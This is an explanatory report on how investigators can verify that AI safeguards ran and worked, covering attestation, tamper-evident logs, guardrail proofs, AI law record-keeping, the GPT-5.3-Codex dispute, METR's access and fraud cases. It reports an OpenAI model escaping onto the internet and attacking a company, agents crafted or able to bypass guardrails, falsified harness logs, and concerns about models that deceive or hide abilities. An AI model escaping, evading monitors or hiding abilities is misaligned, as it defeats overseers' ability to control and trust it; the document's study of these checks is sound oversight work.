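A test can support a claim about 3 March only if someone ran it on or around that day and had the questions and answers timestamped. The stored record from a trusted service also needs a date, because the service may have changed since.

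Running Miao and colleagues' method once an hour would cost about $420 a year, at $0.048 per audit. But with a false alarm rate of 5%, the 8,760 tests would produce about 438 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the tests would then miss more real changes. Hourly tests could also miss an engineer switching a classifier off at 14:02 and back on at 14:10.

A tester's account may not get the same service as everyone else's. During a staged rollout, it might get version 2.3 while the user at issue still has version 2.2. Testing from several accounts in different regions would give better evidence, provided the company cannot identify them as test accounts.

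### Which version ran at 14:05?

The company's deployment log shows that server 17 accepted version 2.3 at 11:20 on 2 March, and its routing log shows that server 17 handled the user's message. Even if both of the company's own logs are accurate, an engineer could have withdrawn the release during the almost 27 hours between the installation and the message, for example at 13:50 on 3 March.

Suppose the company also kept an attestation report from server 17, with the beacon value from 14:04 and a timestamp from 14:06. The investigator computes the expected measurement from the release and the settings file, and it matches the one in the report. Unless someone had tampered with the hardware, server 17 was running version 2.3 with the stated threshold at about 14:05. Only the routing log connects the user with that server, because the user's app, unlike an iPhone using Private Cloud Compute,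 did not check the attestation before sending the message.

Without an attestation report, the best evidence might come from an outsider who happened to be testing the chatbot. Suppose a university sent it 40 indirect messages about suicide between 14:00 and 14:10 and had the results timestamped that evening. The chatbot offered crisis resources in 28 of its replies. That matches version 2.3, which catches about 70% of such messages. Version 2.2 catches 30% and would have caught about 12. The university's accounts almost certainly had version 2.3, or something that performed much like it, but the user's account may have been in a group still waiting for the update.

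## Do runtime logs show that a safeguard ran, and that it worked?

The attestation report shows that server 17 had version 2.3 loaded at about 14:05, but not what the classifier did with the user's message. The usual evidence for that is the company's runtime log.

### An entry for one request

A useful entry for the user's message might look like this:

| Field | Invented value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
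| sequence number | 48120334 | Reveals gaps before or after the entry |
| time | 14:05:12 UTC, 3 March 2026 | Gives the time on the server's clock |
| chatbot model | SHA-256 2be6… | Identifies the model that wrote the reply |
| classifier release | SHA-256 c41d… | Matches the build provenance of version 2.3 |
| settings | SHA-256 70fa… | Fixes the threshold and the mode |
| input hash | e08b… | Matches the entry to one message |
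| score and decision | 0.41, intervene | Records what the classifier concluded |
| action | crisis resources added to reply | Records what the system then did |
| previous entry | 5d77… | Links the entry to the one before |

The recorded time is one of the weaker fields in a log entry. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) gives a sample entry with similar fields and treats its time as self-reported by the system and in need of outside evidence.

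The input hash lets the company keep the log without keeping the user's words. However, anyone who guesses a short message can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the logged hash. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, warns that hashing does not make guessable data confidential. The company can prevent such checks by hashing each message together with a secret random value, which it reveals only to someone entitled to check that message.

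### Chaining the entries

In a chained log, as in Haber and Stornetta's chain of timestamps, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so a change to one entry alters every later hash. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small logging program of this kind by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting entries in 2,000 trials, and the check detected every change.

In those trials, nobody recomputed the hashes after tampering with the log. Nakrani acknowledges that whoever controls the storage can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes, which would take a few seconds for 100,000 entries at the speeds measured. The company therefore has to give an outsider the latest hash at regular intervals, for example by having it timestamped every hour. This adds little computing time, since Beshane's prototype combined 100,000 entries into a signed hash tree in 97 milliseconds. With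 hourly timestamps, the company could still rewrite the entry for 14:05 undetected until 15:00, but not later, for example after the user's family had hired a lawyer.

### Intact logs with false entries

A hash chain protects log entries only after the system has written them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the *harness* of an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. The harness passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. In 14 runs the altered harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

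Dai and colleagues also kept a second log outside the harness, which recorded traffic with the model and the programs that ran on the machine. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test, they fixed the comparison rules in advance and found 64 of 66 alterations. Among 84 unaltered logs, the check for invented material flagged none and the check for missing material flagged 15. Those 15 flags were correct because SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left out some of the model's tool calls without anyone tampering with it.

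People who had only the harness's log did much worse. By majority vote, three readers recognised 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the genuine ones.

An operator who controls both logs can rewrite both. In this study, the outside company that supplied the model had its own copies of all 708 calls in the later test, which matched the second log exactly. A chatbot company that runs its own model has no such supplier, so it would need another outsider to hold a copy. The study covered only five harnesses, on tasks of at most seven minutes.

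### Entries that never reach the log

A system can lose log entries even when nobody is dishonest. Many systems answer first and write the entry a moment later, because this is faster. If the system crashes in between, the entry is lost.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested the opposite design in a service that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool. The service saves each decision to disk before returning it, and returns an error if it cannot save it. Shaw tested 13 kinds of failure, in which parts of the system crashed, froze, slowed down or were cut off, or its storage filled up. The program that sent the requests kept its own list of the decisions it received. In 70 runs it received 125,112 decisions, and all of them were in the log.

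Shaw then let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk and crashed it in five more runs. Seven decisions that the program had received were missing from the log. The hash chain still passed verification every time, because losing the newest entries left a shorter but unbroken chain.

The log also contained decisions that had no effect. In the 70 runs, 287 requests had an entry but no answer arrived, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline. An "intervene" entry is good evidence of a decision, but the user may never have seen the result.

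Waiting for each entry to be saved is slow. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's chain could typically handle about 58 decisions a second while answering 99% of them within half a second. Waiting for the disk reduced Beshane's prototype from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. A large chatbot would need many chains running in parallel. Shaw built both the service and the test, and did not test power failures or a dishonest operator.

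When log entries are numbered, as in Abak's format, a gap in the numbers reveals that entries are missing from the middle of the log. An outsider who knows the latest number can also detect entries missing from the end. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating failures of AI agents, numbers the messages on each monitored channel separately. A message sent by an unmonitored route gets no number, so its absence from the log leaves no gap.

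Brömme suggests measuring the log's coverage:

coverage = expected events with a valid entry ÷ all expected events.

A log's coverage is the number of events it recorded divided by the number expected. The expected number has to come from another source, because a count taken from the log would also leave out the missing events. If a separate counter registered 1,000,000 messages sent to a chatbot on 3 March, and the classifier's log has entries for 998,000 of them, the coverage is 99.8%. Nobody can tell from the log what happened to the other 2,000 messages.

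*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder designed to drop entries rather than delay the agent it observes. In ten test scenarios, it captured every expected model call, but its overall completeness score was only 0.652 because it did not yet record some other kinds of event.

A company might also log only a random sample of requests to save money. A 1% sample of a million messages has 10,000 entries, enough to estimate the share that version 2.3 handled to within about one percentage point. That may satisfy a regulator, but the sample has only a one in 100 chance of including the user's message. Logging only the messages that the classifier flagged is worse for this purpose, because a missing entry for 14:05 could mean either that the classifier classified the message as harmless or that it never received it.

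### What happens when the classifier fails

When a safeguard cannot check a request, it either blocks the request (*fails closed*) or lets it through (*fails open*). *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential data to AI coding tools, fails closed. It blocks the message if its classifier does not respond within 10 seconds or returns unreadable output.

A system that fails open needs to record each unchecked request. In Shaw's design, the program that asks for permission writes a *gap marker* when it goes ahead without a decision. Shaw tested this in 17,810 calls, with crashes of three different components. No fail-closed call went ahead without a recorded approval, and every fail-open call had a decision or a gap marker. Failing open was the default, so an investigator should ask which setting the company used.

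Replacing a failed safeguard with a weaker one can be harder to notice. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a system that sorts patients by urgency from text in Kinyarwanda, a language spoken in Rwanda. An early version used a keyword search whenever no model was loaded. The search caught only a small minority of critical cases and sent most to the routine queue with a confident message. A log that listed only the urgency ratings would have looked normal. The developers removed the keyword search, but they cannot give its exact error rates because they did not keep the script that measured them.

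Failing closed is not obviously right for a self-harm classifier, because a chatbot that stops answering may leave someone in distress without help. The chatbot could instead show a crisis line number whenever the classifier fails. Whatever the company chooses, the log should record the failure, for example as "not checked, classifier timed out".

### Records held by someone else

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves in a simple model that a company's own log cannot establish that every action followed a rule. Suppose the company says that version 2.3 checked every message on 3 March. If there had been one more message, which nobody checked and the company left out of the log, the log would be identical. No method of reading the log can therefore distinguish the two cases, even if the log uses signatures and hash chains.

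Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one reliable outside record of an unchecked message. If the records can neither support nor refute the claim, Zhao proposes that the auditor call it undecidable and name the missing record.

The company's statement about 14:05 concerns a single message, so one reliable entry could support it. But Zhao's model assumes that a company may omit events and never invents them. An investigator who doubts the company cannot rule out invented entries, and will want a second record even for one message.

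Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt for each decision, which gives the log entry's hash and sequence number and states whether the entry had reached the disk. If the chatbot's app saved these receipts on the user's phone, the user's family could demand the matching entry, and the company could not plausibly say that the entry had never existed. The receipt would not prove which model had run, because the prototype takes the model's identity, the user's identity and the time from the program that calls it.

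A separate firm could also run the classifier and keep its own record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, encrypts it so only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log with outside witnesses.

### Keeping entries and disclosing them

The investigator starts work in September. If the company keeps its logs for only 30 days, it deleted the 3 March entry on 2 April. Shaw notes that the EU requires at least six months of log retention for high-risk AI systems, but even that period would have ended on 3 September. A timestamped hash of the entry would survive, but nobody can reconstruct the entry from it. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from whether the company's claim is true.

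Keeping everything for years would be bad for users, whose messages about suicide are among the most private data a company can hold. The company could delete the messages early and keep the rest of each entry longer, including the secret random value used in the input hash. The investigator could then match a message to its entry if the user's phone still had the message.

The investigator also has to check this entry without reading other people's entries. With a simple chain, the investigator would need the full content of every entry between 14:05 and 15:00 to connect the 14:05 entry with the hash timestamped at 15:00. With a hash tree, the company hands over one entry and an inclusion proof that contains only hashes. In Beshane's tests, checking such a proof for a batch of 100,000 entries took about four microseconds.

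*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the content of each entry and can disclose entries one at a time, but it does not guarantee that every event reaches the log. NovaFabric can remove secrets before someone shares a log, and it signs a statement that it did so. After its rules were fixed, it removed all 14 types of planted password or key in a test and left nine harmless lookalikes unchanged. Private details in a conversation are probably harder to find because they have no fixed format.

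If the company discloses single entries, it can also withhold an inconvenient one, such as a switch to trial mode at 14:04. Entries about settings, restarts and new releases don't need to contain any user's data, so the investigator can reasonably ask for all of them from that day.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail*, the system that Jin and colleagues built, produces evidence for each response instead of relying on the operator's log. It is for people who use an AI agent that someone else runs. The developer says that a guardrail is on, but may have skipped it, altered it or set it up wrongly. Users cannot inspect the agent, because its prompts are the developer's trade secrets. The system works like this:

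1. The developer puts a public guardrail and a *wrapper*, the program that controls all traffic to and from the agent, into a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's trusted execution environment. Amazon's system measures both.
2. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
3. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and responses through the guardrail.
4. The enclave obtains a signed document with the measurement and a hash of the response, which can also cover the user's input.
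5. The user verifies the document against the public code and the response.

Verification caught all 210 simulated attacks. Ten changed a line of guardrail code, 100 changed a byte in the signed document, and 100 changed the response. Any correct version of the design should catch these changes, so the results mainly show that the software works as intended. They provide little evidence of whether it would withstand a skilled attacker who looks for a flaw in it.

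The paper gives the average added delay as 34%, which matches the mean of its two measurements on a set of chat messages. The mean of all four is about 30%. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. Jin and colleagues consider this acceptable for a chatbot, but it may be too slow for some companies. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) aims to keep 90% of its guardrail's calls under 100 milliseconds, and creating an attestation would take almost that long by itself.

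The enclave also needed a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. That is about 18 times as much, but only about $140 a month.

The experiments left two gaps that matter for a dispute like the one about 14:05. In the chat demonstration, the signed data covered the response but not the user's input, so the proof could not show which message the agent was answering. The guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside service. The enclave measured the program that called the model, not the model's weights, so users had to trust the service to run the right version.

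Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can study a public guardrail and craft an agent that gets past it. For example, an agent for financial news could give false advice and attach a valid proof to every answer. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail altogether, so they suggest letting developers load only prompts that cannot run as code.

### From running to working

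At its recall of 0.54, Llama Guard 3 would flag about 540 of 1,000 unsafe items and let about 460 through, and the system could issue a valid proof for each of the 460. Llama Guard 3's precision was 0.59, so 41% of its flags were false, and the 540 correct flags would come with about 375 false ones.

The same model can score much higher on another test. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that the model flagged 85% of one set of violations, but only 54% of a set of attacks that use hidden instructions to try to take over an agent. A company could truthfully advertise the 85% while its users faced hidden-instruction attacks.

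To show that version 2.3 worked, the company would need tests of the same release with the same settings, and a reliable date for the results. A test of version 2.2, or of version 2.3 with a lower threshold, would not be enough. The test messages should resemble the ones at issue, in the same language and just as indirect. The company should report both missed messages and false alarms, because a classifier could avoid missing any messages by flagging all of them. The number of test messages also affects how precise the result is. If the classifier catches 350 of 500, its true rate on such messages is probably between 66% and 74%.

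The tests also have to be combined with evidence about the live service. Roughly,

share of dangerous messages that get the right response = share checked × recall × share of decisions carried out.

Suppose the classifier reads only text, and 10% of dangerous messages arrive as speech. If it catches 70% of the dangerous messages it reads, and the chatbot carries out 95% of the classifier's decisions, the safeguard stops about 60% of all dangerous messages (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95). Microsoft tells customers about a similar gap in its Azure AI service, where the content filter does not check the inputs or outputs of audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text.

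### The entry for 14:05

The company hands over entry 48120334 and a proof that it belongs to a hash tree. An outside authority timestamped the tree's top hash at 15:00 on 3 March, so nobody can have written or changed the entry after that. The release hash in the entry, c41d…, matches the one in the build provenance of version 2.3.

The entry is also signed with the key that appears in server 17's attestation report. Only the measured program should be able to use that key, so the investigator no longer depends on the routing log to connect the user with the server. The family provides the message from the user's phone, and the company reveals the secret random value. Hashing the two together gives the input hash in the entry, so version 2.3 read this message.

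The investigator runs the message through the weights from February and gets the same score, 0.41, just above the threshold of 0.40. The settings entries for that day have no gaps in their numbering and show no switch to trial mode, but only the company wrote them.

The best evidence of the action is the copy of the conversation on the phone. The 14:05 reply ends with a crisis line number, as it should according to the log. If the number had been missing, the investigator would have had proof of a correct decision that never reached the user.

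The log does not show whether the user read the whole reply. A phone bill listing a call to the crisis line at 14:20 would be some evidence, but not proof, that the safeguard made a difference.

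## Which records do AI laws require, and can regulators check them?

The company in the invented case kept far more records than it had to. On 3 March 2026, neither the EU AI Act nor the main US state laws on advanced AI required a company to obtain outside timestamps or attestation reports, or to log what a chatbot's self-harm classifier did at 14:05. An investigator dealing with a less careful company would have only the records those laws require.

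### Logs and documents under the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest record-keeping duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Most of these serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are part of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The article specifies which fields an entry needs only for some biometric systems. For other systems, an entry with only a version name and a score might comply.

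Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed, to keep its logs. Article 26 requires the same of *deployers*, who use the system in their work. Both must keep only the logs they control, normally for at least six months. A national authority can demand a provider's logs if it gives its reasons. The Act does not require an accurate clock, a hash chain or a copy held by an outsider. Article 15 requires protection against tampering by unauthorised third parties, which does not cover a provider altering its own logs.

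Providers must keep technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market under Article 18. It must include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, but the signers can write the date themselves. Article 18 lists documents and does not mention the model's weights, so an inspector in 2035 might be able to read a test report but not repeat the test.

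These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives new start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (a 16-month delay) and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products (a 12-month delay). The six-month minimum that Shaw cited was therefore not binding in March 2026. It may never cover the invented chatbot, because Annex III does not list general conversation.

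Even a complete log of the software may omit what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible or to people failing to exercise oversight. For example, a log might show that an employee approved a decision but not whether the employee had read it.

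### Notices and reports on general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind a chatbot. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

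Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations or the provider learns that it will. If the training run described earlier crossed the threshold on 17 January 2026, the notice was due by 31 January at the latest. But developers normally plan their computing power in advance, and if this one knew on 24 November that the run would cross the threshold, the notice was due by 8 December, a week after training began. The Commission can record when the notice arrived, but the date of the crossing comes from the developer's training log.

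Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model and to give the documentation to the AI Office on request. Signatories to the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, agree to keep the documentation, including old versions, for ten years after the model's release. They also promise to protect it from "unintended alterations", but this promise does not cover deliberate changes, such as rewriting a test report.

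For the most capable models, signatories also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time of release. The report is better evidence because the company cannot change the AI Office's copy. It shows what the company said about its safeguards at release, but not whether they were running.

The AI Office can also test a model itself, using a developer interface or the source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its requests.

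### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or substantially change an old one.

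The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

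New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep the dates of every revision to their safety plans, and enough detail about their tests for others to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced much of this with weaker requirements modelled on California's. New York allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York's penalties for missing reports or false statements reach $3 million for repeat violations.

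| Duty | Who sets the date | Who may see the record | Kept for | Would later alteration be detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (EU, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider or deployer | Authorities, on request | At least 6 months | The law does not require it |
| Technical documentation (EU, Article 18) | Provider | Authorities, on request | 10 years | The law does not require it |
| Compute notice (EU, Article 52) | Provider for the crossing, Commission for the notice's arrival | Commission | No period stated | Yes for the notice, no for the training log |
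| Model documentation (EU, Article 53 and Code) | Provider | AI Office, on request | 10 years under the Code | The Code covers only unintended changes |
| Model report (Code) | Provider, with the AI Office's date of receipt | AI Office, and the public in summary if needed | 10 years | Yes, by comparison with the AI Office's copy |
| Framework and release report (SB 53, and RAISE from 2027) | Developer, though outsiders can see when they appear | Everyone, apart from redactions | 5 years for redacted text in California | Only in the public text, if someone saved a copy |

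SB 53 would not help much in the invented case either, because it concerns catastrophes rather than harm to one user. California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, is more relevant. It requires operators to publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That total would not show whether a particular user received a referral on 3 March.

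### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in effect for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, describes it as the first launch the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rules out releasing a model with that rating before safeguards are in place. OpenAI listed several safeguards, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities.

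The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI was missing safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for any model with a high cybersecurity rating, and that SB 53, the California law, had made the framework binding.

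OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had agreed. But OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

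Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led world rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no penalty or court ruling had been publicly reported. A similar argument arose in July, after an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Fortune (2026) quoted safety experts who said OpenAI lacked other safeguards that its framework required.

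Different records would answer different parts of the dispute:

1. **What did the framework require on 5 February?** A copy that an outsider saved before the release would fix the wording.
2. **How did OpenAI interpret it before the release?** The Safety Advisory Group's minutes could show this, if somebody outside the company could vouch for their date.
3. **Which safeguards were running?** Deployment records, and attestation reports if there were any, could show whether OpenAI had the disputed protections anyway.
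4. **How autonomous was the model?** Test reports from before the release, tied to the model's hash, would show what OpenAI knew. Investigators could also retest the saved weights.

The minutes would be the most useful, because OpenAI's defence depends on how it read the rule and what its experts concluded. The system card contains OpenAI's interpretation, so the company did not invent it after the accusation. But a card published at release cannot show whether the Safety Advisory Group applied that interpretation when it approved the model or someone added it afterwards to justify the decision.

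A court would have to decide what the framework meant, even with dated minutes. If OpenAI's statement materially changed the rule, SB 53 gave the company 30 days, until 7 March, to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. Publishing a change later would not excuse a violation on 5 February. The law does not require OpenAI to publish the minutes, so the public may never see them unless the Attorney General brings a case.

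### What outside evaluators can inspect

Some companies let independent evaluators see much more than they publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has had the best-documented access, though its reviews differ a lot in depth. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week attempts, reported in March and October 2026, to find weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both found new vulnerabilities, but such an attempt is good evidence only for the weeks it covered.

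Other reviews were narrower. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with ten business days of access through a developer interface. According to METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The fact that METR tested the model is not evidence that its safeguards were in place.

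On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories defined in advance and decides what falls into them. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples of these categories. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

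METR had been working inside Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR conducted about fifteen staff interviews over eleven weeks and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

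This access let METR question one of Anthropic's statements about a capability on a particular date. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version of the report would have found it much harder to reach that judgement.

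The public still cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White (2026) accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

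METR's reports also depend on the company's cooperation. After an earlier review in 2025, METR warned that its practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game them. Even an evaluator with a company laptop needs an outside timestamp or a second copy of a log to rule out changes to it.

Less is known about what the US government sees. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public therefore cannot tell which records the testers receive, or whether the testers check that the released model is the one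 they tested.

### Should the law require more?

The strongest case is for requiring an outside timestamp on records that companies must keep anyway. A company could send its regulator one 32-byte hash a day covering that day's log entries and documents, or less than 12 kilobytes a year. The regulator could then detect later changes to those records, but not entries that were false or missing from the start.

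The case for keeping logs longer is also fairly strong, because under the EU rules, someone who investigates a high-risk system after two years might find a full description of its safeguards but no record of whether they ran. The law could also require companies to keep the weights of each released model for retesting.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, the promise was unclear, and even perfect records could not have clarified it. Records would be far more useful if a rule specified exactly which safeguards must run, and from when.

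Cost is a reasonable objection to some of these duties. Storing every log entry for years is expensive for a service with millions of users, and smaller companies have fewer engineers to set up the systems. But a daily hash costs almost nothing compared with the safeguards themselves. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing its models had taken "substantial engineering work", according to Fortune (2026).

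Trade secrets are a better reason to limit publication than to limit record-keeping. METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, four of them labelled as intellectual property. It concluded that disclosing these passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving public understanding of the risk. The redactions in November were more serious because they covered most of the best evidence. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could examine such evidence without giving it to competitors.

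The security objection is stronger, since every additional copy of a sensitive record gives attackers another target. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for unreleased models. Even so, attackers stole a METR access key for public models in March 2026, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses (*Update on Security at METR*, 2026). A regulator that collected logs from every large AI company would be a more attractive target. It could hold only the hashes and request individual records when it needed them, but it would then depend on the companies having kept those records.

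## How have false claims to have a capability or control been disproved?

US authorities have challenged several companies' statements that a technology worked or that a protection was in place. They relied mainly on internal messages, staffing and the companies' own reports, and hardly at all on the kinds of signed and timestamped records described so far. One case ended in a jury verdict, two in settlements and one in a dismissal, and one has yet to reach trial.

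### The people behind Presto's drive-through system

Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, sold a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-throughs. In five filings between 21 October 2022 and 1 May 2023, it told investors that the product eliminated "human order taking". The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) sets out how the first version of Presto's own technology handled an order:

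1. Software turned the customer's speech into text.
2. The text appeared in front of a worker at another site, for example in the Philippines or India.
3. The worker entered the order.
4. The system turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the customer.

Every order needed a worker. Presto began to pilot a more advanced version in June 2023, but workers still entered about 70% of orders in that version.

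The name "Presto Voice" added to the confusion because it referred to three different systems, all of which were in use at different restaurants by mid-2023. From November 2021 to September 2022, all the units Presto deployed ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, although Presto called it "our technology" in its filings.

Messages from Presto's executives show that they knew about the workers. In October 2022 one of them warned colleagues that the term "automation rate" suggested there was no supervision, "which isn't true". Another objected in January 2023 that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". The best evidence of how the product worked came from Presto, which described the workers' role in filings from October to December 2023, after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

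On 14 January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law. It did not impose a fine, and it took the company's poor finances into account. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

To detect Presto's false claim, an investor needed a runtime log that recorded who entered each order. Remote attestation would not have exposed it, because Presto's speech recognition was running and a signed report from the server would have confirmed that.

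### Nate's automated shopping

Albert Saniger founded Nate, whose app was supposed to complete purchases on shopping websites by itself. He has pleaded not guilty to criminal fraud charges, and the allegations in the case have not been proved. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that an investor's employee asked how often a human had to step in, and that Saniger replied on 28 February 2020 that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and exceeded 99% for the company's target customers and the websites they used most. The complaint also alleges that workers were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time.

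In a message of 11 June 2021, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The message bears directly on the funding round that closed that month, but it is weaker evidence about February 2020, more than 15 months earlier. For that date, the SEC cites how Nate sent orders to its contractors and what its engineers had told Saniger.

Nate also had a system record that could have answered the investor's question. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a dashboard displayed the automation rate, and that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. A timestamped hash of the dashboard would have preserved the figures for a later investigation, but investors would have learned nothing from it unless Nate also let them see the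 figures.

One investor's employee bought something with the app, and the purchase appeared to work. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers standing by during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they should complete promptly. An outside test is weak evidence if the company knows who is testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes a similar trick in the case of the truck maker Nikola, whose promotional video showed a prototype that appeared to be driving along a road but, according to the SEC, was rolling downhill.

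Staffing is harder to fake. Prosecutors allege that Nate used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center. If a manual order takes five minutes, one worker can complete 96 in an eight-hour day, and a hundred workers can complete 9,600. If people handled only 7% of orders, as Saniger's lower figure implies, Nate would have needed about 137,000 orders a day to keep a hundred workers busy. An investor who saw the contractors' invoices and the number of orders could have spotted the contradiction without understanding the software.

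Nate raised over $42 million and closed in January 2023. According to Quinn Emanuel, the Nate case was, as of June 2026, the first over AI claims to investors to head for trial instead of a settlement. The court had set a status conference for 5 November.

### A jury verdict on "complete and working"

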